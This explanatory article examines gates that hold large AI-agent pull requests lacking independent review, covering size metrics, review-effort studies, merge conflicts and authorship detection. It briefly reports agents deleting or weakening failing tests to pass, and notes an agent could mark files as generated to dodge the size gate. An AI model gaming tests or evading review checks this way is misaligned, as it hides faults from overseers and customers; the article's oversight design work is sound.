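# Gating large unreviewed code changes from AI coding agents

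## How an agent's code reaches production

An AI coding agent is a program built on a large language model that carries out programming tasks described in plain words. It reads the existing code, edits it, runs it and submits the result. Agents write changes faster than people can read them, so organisations that use them need a rule for which changes may ship. An automatic rule of this kind is called a gate. One simple gate checks the size of a change and whether anyone independent has reviewed it. The problems such a gate can catch depend on the steps between a developer's request and production, the software that customers use.

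### From a request to a pull request

A software team keeps its code in a shared codebase under version control, which records every past state of the code and who changed what and when. This lets several people work on the same files and lets the team undo mistakes. The team treats one version, the main branch, as the official one. Developers work on side copies, also called branches, until their work is ready to be added to the main branch.

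Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. With an autocomplete tool, the developer opens a file, starts typing, and accepts or rejects the few lines the tool suggests at the cursor. The developer still decides which files to change and sees each line as it goes in. With an agent, the developer describes the feature in a sentence or two. The agent searches the codebase for the order records, chooses the files to edit, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages, and tries again until the errors stop. The developer may see nothing until the work is finished, and can start other agents in the meantime. According to *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide from GitHub, which sells its own agent, one developer can start a dozen sessions before lunch.

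The agent saves its work as one or more commits. A commit is a snapshot of a set of edits, labelled with an author, a time and a short message. The commits sit on a side branch, so they don't affect anyone else yet. If the agent has added 1,100 lines and deleted 100, the size of the change, counted as lines added plus lines deleted, is 1,200. The change is agent-authored because an agent wrote most of it, even if the developer's name is on the commit.

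The next step is the pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared codebase. It shows colleagues the added and deleted lines next to the old code, under a description of what the change does. Agents write these descriptions too. In *Anti-patterns*, a guide to working with agents, the software developer Willison warns that the descriptions look convincing and that whoever files the pull request should check both them and the code before asking anyone else to review it.

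### Tests, review and merge

Opening a pull request usually starts the automated tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For the spreadsheet feature, a test might create a customer with three orders and check that the file has three rows. If a test fails, the pull request normally cannot go further.

Passing tests show only that the code does what somebody thought to check. The three-row test would pass even if any customer could download any other customer's orders by editing a web address. GitHub's guide lists this kind of fault, a missing permission check on a path that no test exercises, among the errors to look for in agent-written code that runs cleanly but is still wrong. It also warns that some agents, when a test fails, delete the test or change the command that runs it so that the failure no longer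 counts. A team needs to record separately whether a change was tested and whether it was reviewed, because either can happen without the other.

In review, another person reads the code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process: the author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the result, reject it or wait for another round. At Google, according to the company's book about its engineering practice, the latest version needs a "looks good to me" from one colleague by default. It also needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase, unless the author is an owner.

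Merging, which Google's engineers call "committing", adds the change to the main branch, where other developers and agents start building on it. Customers cannot use the change until the team deploys it by building a new version of the software and installing it on the machines that serve them. Many teams deploy in batches (92 percent, according to Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software), so a merged change may sit for days before it goes out. Even then, it may stay behind a feature flag, a switch that keeps the code off until the team turns it on for chosen users. Octopus Deploy's *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI* proposes that teams count the changes that have passed review but that no user can yet reach.

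Code can be merged before it is active, so a gate's position affects what it protects. Stopping the spreadsheet change before the merge keeps a faulty permission check out of the shared code. Stopping it at deployment protects customers, but colleagues may already have built on it. Merging the change with its flag off postpones the danger to customers, but still no one has read the code.

### What code review is for

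*The End of Code Review* (2026) traces code review to Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM. These inspections followed fixed stages from planning to follow-up and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Modern review is lighter, and reviewers do it in a web page or an application at a time that suits them.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a study done well before coding agents existed, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft about why they review code, and 44 percent ranked finding defects first. But when the researchers sorted 570 comments from real reviews, only 14 percent concerned defects, most of them simple logic errors, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer or less redundant code. They note that the sample is small and comes from one company, but their interviews were consistent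 with this result. Independent review makes a harmful change less likely to get through but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch it, so a gate that relies on review can also miss harmful changes.

Review also teaches a second person on the team how part of the system works, so that person can repair it. A separate benefit is checking that other engineers can understand the change. Google considers this check more important than catching errors, because code is read many more times than it is written and the reviewer is typically the first person other than the author to look at it.

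Review also makes people responsible for a change. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to make a change that might break the product without the team's knowledge. A review records that a named colleague agreed to the change, and under Google's rules an owner of the code has also agreed to accept it there. An agent cannot take on that responsibility, so if the shop's spreadsheet feature leaks orders, a person has to answer for it. The review record shows who had the chance to object.

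Bacchelli and Bird found that finding defects required reviewers to understand a change more deeply than any other purpose of review did, and 91 percent of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. When the written description did not help, reviewers often went to ask the author in person. That works when the author has thought the change through. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers, and 49 percent said that they now more often meet authors who cannot explain or justify a change, while 26 percent said less often. One interviewee described asking authors why they had done something a certain way and hearing that the AI had done it and they had left it.

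### Why the default worked, and what changed

Reviewing everything was a reasonable default as long as writing a change took longer than reading it, because developers could review code roughly as fast as they wrote it. *Modern Code Review*, a study by researchers at Google, analysed the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. Graphite's *Critique and Gerrit* quotes the results: the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median review took under four hours in total. Small changes got a first response in less than an hour, and very large ones in about five hours. Google had invested heavily in its review process, so its reviews were probably faster than most companies could manage, but reviewing kept pace with writing elsewhere too. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou, whose company sells software that automates merging, puts the old limit at perhaps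 two pull requests per developer per day, and says review kept up easily because there was not much to review.

That balance has gone, at least where researchers have measured it. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56 percent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Sixty percent said they now encounter pull requests that are too large more often, and 13 percent said less often. These are developers' own impressions, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part. Counts from another company, which had set out to double its engineers' output with AI, point the same way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1 times as many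 pull requests there but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

Octopus Deploy questions whether review is now the constraint, arguing that if approved changes are piling up before deployment, faster review would not get them to customers any sooner. That may well be right about delivery speed, but when a reviewer has only twenty minutes for a 1,200-line pull request, the team still has to decide whether the change needs a careful reading, however long it will then wait for deployment.

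### The gate in its simplest form

Some organisations have settled the matter by going to one end or the other. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review code at all, and *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents have superseded human inspection. Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request. A gate on size and review status sits between these positions. It reserves compulsory reading for the changes that a hurried reviewer is least likely to take in. In its simplest form the rule is:

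> If a change is agent-authored, and its size exceeds a set limit, and it lacks independent review, hold it.

The rule holds a change only when all three conditions are true. If the limit were 500 lines, for example, the shop's 1,200-line spreadsheet change would be held. A 60-line agent-authored change would go through, as would a 1,200-line one that a colleague had reviewed and approved. The rule doesn't cover large changes written by hand, which remain subject to any review policy the team already has.

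An independent reviewer neither wrote the change nor instructed the agent that wrote it. The developer who asked for the spreadsheet feature should read the code, as Willison insists, but that reading does not release the change, because the same person may have misunderstood the task. This condition is hard to meet. Raida and Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology examined 25,264 agent pull requests from public projects between May and July 2025. In 78.9 percent of them, a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). Public projects often have only one active maintainer, so companies may differ. Still, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that in a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by an AI review vendor, 47 percent said that their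 organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

To release a held change, the developer can usually find a reviewer or split the change into smaller pull requests. GitHub's guide recommends asking for a split when an agent's work arrives too large and without a plan. Splitting can be difficult, however. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes how her team at Google Cloud tried to break up an enormous agent-assisted rewrite that no single reviewer could grasp. The first part could not merge without the second, the second needed the third, and the third was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main branch was broken.

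The gate can hold a harmless change or pass a harmful one. If an agent renames a function everywhere it appears, the change may run to 2,000 lines without changing the product's behaviour, but it still sits in a queue until a colleague has time to confirm that. A two-line edit that removes a permission check passes because it is far below any plausible limit, and a large change can pass with a fault that its independent reviewer overlooks. Lowering the limit reduces the number of harmful changes that pass unread, but it also holds more harmless ones. It doesn't help when a reviewer reads the code but misses the fault. An engineer in the study by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the problem at hand but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team found out only after the code had merged.

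## Measuring the size of a change and what it predicts

A gate that limits the size of a change needs a way to measure it. Version control automatically counts edits to text, but a team must adjust that count to find out how much a colleague would have to read.

### Lines, files and components

Git, the version control system that GitHub uses, compares two versions of a file line by line and reports an edited line as one line deleted and one line added. If a developer corrects one word, the size of the change is therefore 2. Researchers call this count churn. It is easy to compute and works in every programming language.

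Churn also depends on how wordy the code is. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that in one group of companies the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, attributes this to AI writing more lines than people do. That may be right, but teams could also have started giving agents bigger tasks, and a line count can't separate the two causes.

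Other counts measure how far a change reaches. Three changes to the online shop could have the same line count, 200. One adds a new page in a single file. Another renames a function that 100 files each mention once, which deletes one line and adds one line in every file. The last alters how the shop rounds prices, in the code for payments, tax and invoices. The rename has by far the highest file count, although it is the easiest to check. A count of components, the main parts of the system, shows that the rounding change needs people who know three parts of the shop, but the rename probably touches even more components. Counting components also requires a map that assigns each file to a component, usually by directory or owning team.

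Researchers who want to express spread in one number often use entropy. If *p*ₖ is the share of the changed lines that falls in file *k*, then

> H = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy H is 0 when all the changed lines are in one file, 1 when they are split evenly between two files, and about 0.29 when one of two files has 95 percent of them. Both two-file changes have a file count of 2, but entropy is lower for the one that rewrites a single file and adjusts a few lines in the other.

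Some evidence suggests that review is less effective when a change touches more files. Bosu, Greiler and Bird found in 2015 that the share of useful review comments at Microsoft fell as the number of files in a change rose, according to Farrag's *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026). Farrag studied the unchanged code that a reviewer has to know, which none of these measures includes. Of 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests in public projects, 6.5 percent named an existing file, function or other item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. These comments were more common in larger codebases, so a reviewer may need to know more to review a 200-line change in a large system than in a small one.

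### What to leave out of the count

Much of a raw line count can come from text that nobody would read line by line, usually lock files. A lock file records the exact version of every outside library a program uses, called its dependencies, including the libraries that those libraries need. The tool that downloads the dependencies generates this file, and adding one library can change thousands of lines.

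Generated files are files that a fixed tool produces from another file, such as code for calling a web service that the tool derives from a description of that service. A team can safely leave them out when measuring the size of a change if its automated checks run the tool again and confirm that the output is identical. The file the tool starts from should count in full. Agent-written code is not generated in this sense, because running the agent again would not reliably give the same text.

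Git counts moved code twice. If an agent moves 150 lines from one file to another, Git reports 150 deletions and 150 additions, although the reviewer has no new text to read.

Suppose that the agent building the shop's spreadsheet feature adds a library for writing spreadsheet files, moves some existing date-formatting code into a shared file, and then writes the feature itself. Git reports 3,400 changed lines:

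| Part of the change | Lines in Git's count | Lines to read | Other checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file | 2,600 | 0 | Which libraries the change adds or updates, and where they come from |
| Moved code | 300 | 0 | Whether the text is identical and still works in its new place |
| Everything else | 500 | 500 | None |
| Total | 3,400 | 500 | |

With a limit of 500 lines, a gate that uses Git's count holds this change, but one that uses the adjusted count lets it through because 500 does not exceed the limit. The choice of exclusions can therefore matter as much as the limit itself.

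Lines that don't count towards size still need checking. One altered line in a lock file can point to a tampered copy of a library, so dependency changes deserve their own rule whatever their size. Moving code without editing it can also change what the program does. If an agent moves the line that sends out customer data above the line that checks permission, the program leaks that data. The gate should take the list of excluded files from the main branch. Otherwise, an agent could reduce the measured size of its change by marking a file as generated in the same pull request that adds it.

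Tests are harder to deal with. Counting them penalises thoroughness, since a 300-line feature with 250 lines of tests exceeds a 500-line limit while the same feature without tests passes. Ignoring them is dangerous because some agents delete or weaken failing tests, as GitHub's guide for reviewers warns. One workable compromise is to count edits and deletions in existing tests but not new test files, which may be useless but don't normally run in production.

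*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the fixes that follow merged agent pull requests, also excludes boilerplate, the routine files that tools or templates supply. It measures size by counting the remaining files.

### Commit, pull request or running total

A team also has to choose the stretch of work over which it counts changed lines. Counting per commit is the weakest option, because an agent may save a 1,200-line feature as twelve commits of 100 lines, each of which would pass a 500-line limit. Adding the commits together can overstate the change. If ten successive commits each rewrite the same 100 lines, the added and deleted lines total 2,000, but comparing the first version with the last shows at most 200.

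Counting per pull request avoids both problems because it compares the finished branch with the main branch, which is the comparison a reviewer sees. However, it encourages splitting large changes, which is good practice when somebody reads the parts. If nobody does, four pull requests of 300 lines each put 1,200 unread lines into the main branch without any of them reaching the limit. This can happen without anyone intending it, since an agent told to keep its pull requests small will split changes routinely.

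To close this gap, the gate keeps a running total of agent-authored lines that have merged without independent review, and holds the next change that would take the total over the limit. In the example, the first 300-line pull request merges. The second would bring the total to 600, so the gate holds it until a colleague has read both.

The running total needs more careful design than a count for a single pull request. With one total for a whole codebase, twenty busy agents could reach the limit in a morning, after which the gate would block even a spelling fix. Separate totals for each component avoid this and make it clear who should review the code. The gate can either add up every edit or compare the current code with the last version that a person reviewed. If an agent adds a 400-line module on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday, the edits total 800 lines, but the comparison shows nothing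 left to read. The comparison is a better guide to reading time, but it doesn't show that the module may have run in production for two days. It also includes lines that colleagues wrote and reviewed in the meantime, which the gate must subtract.

The running total of unreviewed changes should fall only when someone has read the accumulated changes, because approving the latest pull request does not cover the earlier ones. The research described below studies individual pull requests, so it gives no direct guidance on where to set the limit for a running total.

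### The circuit breaker study

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how well the size of an agent's pull request predicts how much work it will take to review. They presented the study, *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, at MSR 2026, a conference on mining software repositories. They call their model a circuit breaker because they want it to stop high-effort pull requests before anyone starts reviewing them.

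Their data came from AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests on GitHub that several other studies in this section also use. They analysed 33,707 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars each. OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the pull requests.

For each pull request, the researchers added up all reviews and comments, including automated ones, and called the total its effort score. They labeled a pull request high-effort if its score was high enough to rank in the top fifth of the training data. Leaving out the automated messages changed only about 1 percent of these labels. The score measures only discussion, so a reviewer who spends an hour reading and then approves without commenting adds very little to it.

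The model used only facts available when the agent submitted the pull request, including lines added and deleted, the number of files, entropy, file types, the length of the description, and whether the description contained a plan. It ranked pull requests by how likely they were to be high-effort. If maintainers had reviewed only the top 20 percent of the ranking, they would have caught 69 percent of the high-effort pull requests.

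If 200 of 1,000 pull requests are high-effort and a team can review only 200, choosing at random would find about 40 of the high-effort ones. The model's ranking would find 138 and miss 62, and the team's other 62 reviews would go to pull requests that turned out to need little discussion. This result comes from the full model, so it doesn't show how well a simple size limit would work, and Dao and colleagues do not say which of their tests produced it. The review budget is also measured in pull requests rather than hours, and a ranking that favours large changes would use far more than 20 percent of the team's reading time.

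The researchers compared models using AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of high-effort pull requests a model catches against the share of others it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. AUC is also the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen other one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

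| Test | Size alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Later pull requests from the same collection | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Pull requests from unseen repositories | 0.65 | 0.83 |

One test trained the model on the earliest 80 percent of pull requests and had it rank the rest, so the same projects could appear in both the training and test data. In that test, size alone did almost as well as all the features together. The other test used only repositories that were not in the training data, and size alone put roughly one in three pairs of pull requests in the wrong order.

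Dao and colleagues attribute the drop to confounding, with size partly standing in for some other factor. They don't establish what that factor was, but the agent is a plausible candidate. In their data, 42.9 percent of Codex's pull requests merged within a minute, against 0.1 percent of GitHub Copilot's. Dautovi and Wu (2026) sampled the same collection in *VeeReview* and found that Codex also had the smallest median change of five agents, at 65 lines. A small pull request in such a mixture often comes from Codex, in a project where changes merge before anyone has commented. In that case, size predicts low effort because it indicates the agent and team involved, which helps much less in a project with different habits.

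The 0.93 score comes partly from ranking pull requests from different projects against each other, which a gate inside one project never has to do. A team should therefore not expect to reach 0.93 in its own codebase, even after months of collecting data.

The researchers also checked whether their model was merely detecting size. They sorted pull requests into four groups by size and ranked them within each group. Among those of 124 to 324 lines, half of the full model's top fifth were high-effort, compared with a third when ranked by size alone. Among those under 51 lines, the model's AUC was 0.96, yet only 3.5 percent of its top fifth were high-effort. High-effort pull requests were so rare in that group that even an excellent ranking flagged mostly pull requests that were not high-effort, which the AUC alone does not show.

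The researchers found that some of the cases their model missed were small pull requests that seemed safe but stalled because the agent could not handle a reviewer's feedback. They still recommend flagging any pull request with more than 500 added lines, but that threshold needs its own justification.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports a less optimistic result. It also used AIDev and information available at submission, but to predict the number of review comments and the hours until merging. The models explained 20 percent of the variation in comments and 12 percent of the variation in merging time. Measures of size mattered more for these predictions than for predicting acceptance, but much of the outcome probably depended on reviewers' availability and the team's habits. The two studies are compatible,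 because finding the most discussed fifth is easier than predicting an exact number. Pansuriya and colleagues conclude that such models should advise maintainers and leave the decision to them, which their results support.

Neither study predicts defects. A long discussion may make a change safer, because reviewers may have found a fault and had the agent correct it. A faulty change that merges within a minute has an effort score near zero, but nobody has had time to catch the fault. In Dao and colleagues' data, 28.3 percent of pull requests merged almost at once. A prediction of low effort is therefore not a sign of low risk for a gate meant to catch harmful changes that nobody has read.

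### Merge conflicts

Large changes can also conflict with other people's work. A merge conflict occurs when two changes edit the same lines and Git cannot combine them. This is more likely when several agents work in one codebase, and *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) points out that agents may submit pull requests to the same repository at the same time.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, measured how often agent pull requests cause merge conflicts. They took pull requests that were still open or that maintainers had closed without merging, rebuilt the relevant version of each codebase, and recorded whether Git's merge command failed. Of the 107,026 pull requests they could process, about 28 percent produced a conflict. Half of the conflicting pull requests had conflicts in no more than two files.

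The researchers then sorted the pull requests by size into ten equal groups. In the group with a median size of 2 lines, 9.9 percent had conflicts. The rate was nearly 30 percent at a median of 25 lines, levelled off at 32 to 33 percent for groups with medians between 46 and 185 lines, and fell slightly for the largest changes.

This is a poor argument for a limit of several hundred lines. Nearly all the increase comes before a change reaches 50 lines, so if an 800-line pull request were split into four parts of 200, each part would have about the same chance of a conflict as the original. The figures also leave out merged pull requests, whose authors may have resolved conflicts before merging, and the researchers had no matching human pull requests for comparison. They did not adjust the size results for the agent, although about 32 percent of Codex's pull requests had conflicts, compared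 with 15 percent of Copilot's.

A merge conflict takes time to fix, but it is visible because Git can't complete the merge until someone resolves it. The resolution is dangerous because it can introduce new code after a reviewer has approved the old version.

### The chance of merging

Dao and colleagues note that research from before coding agents were common found only weak correlations between the size of a change and how fast it merged. They chose to predict discussion partly for that reason.

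For agents, researchers have looked more often at whether a change merges at all. The most explicit test of size is *The Dose Makes the Agent* (2026) by Destefanis, de Souza Santos and colleagues. It borrows dose-response analysis from medicine, where researchers ask how an effect changes as the dose rises. The paper treats the size of a change as the dose, and the probability of merging and the friction in review as the responses. According to Farrag, every agent in the study was less likely to have a change merged when the change was larger, which makes it less likely that one unusual agent produced the pattern. This doesn't show where to set a size limit, though, because the probability might decline steadily, without a sudden drop at any size.

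Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, also found that larger changes were less likely to merge. They studied 33,596 agent pull requests, of which 71.5 percent had merged. They accounted for the agent and for whether anyone had reviewed the pull request by using a regression, which estimates each factor's association with merging while holding the others constant. Having at least one review was more strongly associated with merging than size was, perhaps because reviewers spend time on changes that already look promising.

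Task type may explain part of the link between size and merging. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that 84 percent of agents' documentation changes merged, against 55 percent of changes meant to improve performance. Nachuma and Zibran did not adjust for task type, so if documentation changes also tend to be smaller, their results will make size look more important than it is. The main predictors of merging also differ by agent. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), they were the size of a change and its number of commits for Copilot, and review and discussion for Cognition's Devin.

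Even a firm link between size and rejection would not show that large changes are faulty, because a maintainer may reject a large, correct change that doesn't fit the project or that nobody has time to read. Nachuma and Zibran closely read 60 pull requests, half of which had not merged. The main reason for rejection was disagreement over design in ten cases, an incomplete solution in seven, and incorrect code or failing tests in two. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) start from the suspicion that merge outcomes alone are an unreliable measure of what an agent can do.

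### Matching checks

Dautovi and Wu found that larger agent changes arrive with more testing, although they could not validate the tool they used. The tool, VeeReview, looks for evidence that each kind of work in a pull request comes with a suitable check. For example, new logic inside a module calls for a unit test, which runs that code alone, and a changed connection between two parts calls for a test of both together. VeeReview examines four such pairs, using a fixed rule for module logic and unit tests and a language model for the other three.

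Across 3,648 agent pull requests, the share of pairs with both the work and the check rose from 13.3 percent in changes under 50 lines to 38.0 percent in changes of 1,000 to 5,000 lines, then fell to 32.5 percent above 5,000 lines. Measuring size in characters or files gave the same pattern.

Much of the rise occurs because small changes have less to check. A five-line fix, for example, may not touch the connections between components. VeeReview marked 45.8 percent of pairs as not applicable in the smallest changes and 18.5 percent in those of 1,000 to 5,000 lines. Excluding those pairs makes the increase smaller, but the figure still rises from about 25 to 47 percent.

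The tool itself is the larger problem. Dautovi and Wu set a target in advance of at least 80 percent agreement between the tool and human judges on every pair, but agreement ranged from 4 to 60 percent. The two human judges also hardly agreed with each other. For the largest changes, the language model often received only part of the code because the text exceeded its limit. These results are too weak to show that big agent changes are well tested, but they do give a team reason to check for tests directly instead of relying on a line count.

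### Size and defects

Most evidence on whether larger changes contain more faults predates coding agents. In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), Mockus and Weiss studied updates to a large telephone switching system's software. They used the number of lines, files and subsystems in each update, the type of change and the developers' experience to try to predict which updates would cause a failure. An update's spread across the system and its developers' experience proved essential to the prediction. This supports counting the components a change touches as well as its lines.

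Later researchers applied the idea to individual commits, under the name "just-in-time" defect prediction. They usually start from a commit that fixes a bug, find the lines it corrected, and trace those lines back to the commit that introduced them. They label that earlier commit as faulty and train a model to recognize similar commits. This labeling misses faults that nobody has fixed and sometimes picks the wrong commit.

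In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), Kamei, Shihab and colleagues tested models that predict which code changes are faulty on six open-source and five commercial projects. The models used the size and spread of each change, the history of the files and the developer's experience. On average, they classified 68 percent of changes correctly and identified 64 percent of the faulty ones. A team could find 35 percent of the faulty changes with 20 percent of the effort needed to inspect every change.

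That 35 percent isn't directly comparable with the 69 percent in the circuit breaker study because the budgets differ. Kamei and colleagues measured effort by the number of changed lines, so inspecting a large change used up more of the budget. This raises an objection to gating by size. A large change may be more likely to contain a fault simply because it contains more code, but it also takes longer to read. A reviewer with one free hour might find more faults in ten small changes than in one big one. The gate, however, is meant to stop a large body of code from entering the product when only its author understands it. That aim is sensible whether or not large changes have more faults per line.

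The older results may not carry over to agents. Experience was one of the strongest predictors for human developers, and it has no obvious equivalent for an agent that starts each session without memory of the last. Size may also mean something different, because a person who writes 1,000 lines has usually spent days on the problem, while an agent can produce 1,000 lines as easily as 100.

None of the agent studies described here tests whether the size of a change predicts a defect in production. *Who Finishes the Job?* comes closest because it looks for verified fixes within 30 days of a merge, but it includes size only as a control. Meta's risk score is designed to predict production incidents directly, but it uses more than size. To learn whether its own large agent changes fail more often, a team will have to link each merged change to the fixes and incidents that follow it.

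## Establishing who wrote a change and who reviewed it

A gate can compute the size of a change from its text alone. It is harder to establish whether an agent wrote the change and whether someone independently reviewed it, because Git stores only part of what people did. A developer can commit an agent's code under their own name, and a colleague can approve it without opening a file.

### Recognising agent-authored changes

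The clearest sign that an agent wrote a change is the account that opened the pull request. GitHub's Copilot agent and Devin use accounts marked as bots. Other agents add a note to each commit, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and some save their work on branches whose names start with a fixed prefix, such as "codex/". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) searched for all three signs in public code from AI developers and found them in about 17 percent of the pull requests submitted between April and June 2026.

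They treat that figure as a minimum. The command-line version of OpenAI's Codex adds no note by default, and an agent that edits files on a developer's own machine may leave no sign once the developer commits the result. Squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one, can also erase notes. A gate that runs before the merge can still read them, but they may be missing from the main branch afterward.

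Branch names also produce false alarms. Bodkin and colleagues checked samples of pull requests attributed to agents by branch name alone. They could confirm an agent's involvement for 98 percent of the "copilot/" branches and 95 percent of the "codex/" ones, but for only 49 percent of "cursor/" and 42 percent of "claude/". Many of the others may still have been agents' work, since a branch that a person named looks the same as one that an agent started and a person continued. The uncertain cases hardly affected the researchers' total, but they matter more for a gate, which is applied to each change separately.

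Teams can also ask developers to declare an agent's involvement with a label or a prefix in the commit message, but public projects seldom do. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) read documents from 145 projects that mentioned agents. Only 19 projects gave guidance on using agents, most often a request to disclose their use. Labels rely on developers' memory and honesty, and if a gate holds only labelled changes, a developer in a hurry has a reason to leave the label off.

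A company that supplies its developers with agents can also log each session and match the agent's edits to the commit. The logs include local work that leaves no trace in Git, but not work done with tools the company doesn't control. Mixed work is still hard to classify. If a developer rewrites half of an agent's 800 lines, the team can see the proportions in the logs but not whether the developer understood the other half.

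Researchers also have trouble establishing who wrote a change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) had to remove 1,044 pull requests from a collection labelled as human-written after finding that bots or agents had created them.

### One rule for all authors

A team can avoid most of the work of establishing who wrote a change by holding every change that exceeds the size limit and lacks independent review, whoever or whatever wrote it. Nobody then gains by hiding an agent's involvement. The rule also covers large handwritten changes that only their author has read, which carry the same risk because nobody available has read the code when the author is on holiday.

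The wider rule would make more handwritten changes wait, but the added delay may be modest where review is already normal. In the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people other than the author had reviewed nearly 80 percent of the merged pull requests with no detected AI use, so the rule would add holds only for the large changes among the rest. A team that rarely reviews anything would notice the delay much more.

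The argument for treating agents' changes differently is that someone who writes code by hand has at least worked through it. Reviewers seem to agree. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent said they needed more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one. If doubts remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-authored pull request, while 19 percent said they would block a human-authored one. Reviewers with a long queue may behave differently from how they answer a survey.

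Experiments give less reason to think that a label alone improves review. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment with 28 participants in which those who knew that a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking. In a larger experiment with 385 developers, labelling a revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect on whether they accepted it, but more complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions.

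On balance, one rule for everyone is the better default. The team should still record an agent's involvement where it can, to compare failure rates later and to know who instructed the agent.

### Degrees of review

Review status is often reduced to a yes or a no, but a gate needs at least five values:

| Review status | What the record contains | What may have happened | Should it release a large change? |
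|---|---|---|---|
| No record | No review or approval | Nobody looked, or somebody read the code and left no trace | No |
| AI review only | Comments or an approval from a program | The program found nothing serious, or missed it | No |
| Silent approval | A person's approval without a comment | An hour's reading, or one click | Yes, if the person is independent, though the evidence is weak |
| Commented human review | A person's approval and written comments | The person engaged with at least part of the change | Yes, if the person is independent |
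| Stale approval | A person's approval of an earlier version | Nobody has read the newest lines | Only after a fresh approval |

Reviewers can comment on a change without approving it, so a gate that counts comments will release changes that nobody approved. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) examined 3,109 agent pull requests that had received review comments. In 79 percent of them, the reviews containing those comments neither approved the change nor formally requested a revision. The data excludes approvals without comments, so the true share of pull requests without any approval is lower.

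Silent approval is the hardest value to handle. It has become more common at one company whose engineers use agents heavily, and it may mean that reviewers trust the code or that they have stopped reading it. A team could refuse to accept it for large changes, but reviewers would soon learn to type "looks good". Software would struggle to tell such remarks from real feedback. Duma and colleagues tried to separate the two when they classified comments, but gave up because their annotators disagreed so often. It would be more useful to require the approver of a large change to write a sentence or two about what they checked. That wouldn't prove they read the code, but it would give a colleague something specific to question.

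An approval becomes stale when the code changes after it. If a colleague approves the shop's 1,200-line spreadsheet feature and the agent then resolves a merge conflict by adding 40 lines to the permission check, the approval covers code the colleague has never seen. The safe response is to cancel the approval and show the colleague only what changed since the version they read. In a busy codebase this may happen several times before a large change merges, which is irritating, but reading 40 lines takes a few minutes.

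### Who counts as independent

The developer who instructed an agent doesn't count as an independent reviewer, partly because they may have misunderstood the task. Counting them would also let developers get around a rule that requires a colleague's approval. They could have an agent write 1,200 lines instead of writing them by hand, then approve the change without involving a second person.

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository requires approvals, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else must approve it before the merge. GitHub can apply this rule because its Copilot agent runs on its own service, which records who asked for the work. An agent that several developers share through one bot account may leave no such record, so a team that uses one should have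 it write the requester's name in every pull request.

A reviewer can also start instructing the agent. GitHub invites people to ask Copilot for revisions by mentioning it in a comment, or to push commits to its branch themselves. Duma and colleagues found that 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2 percent on human pull requests in the same repositories. Some of these instructions presumably came from the developer who started the job, and others from reviewers.

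Reviewers have always asked for corrections, so asking the agent to correct a line should not disqualify a reviewer, though a strict reading of the definition of independent review would. But a reviewer who rejects the agent's design and dictates another has become an author of the new version. A sensible rule is that if the reviewer's instructions produced a substantial part of the final code, somebody else should read that part.

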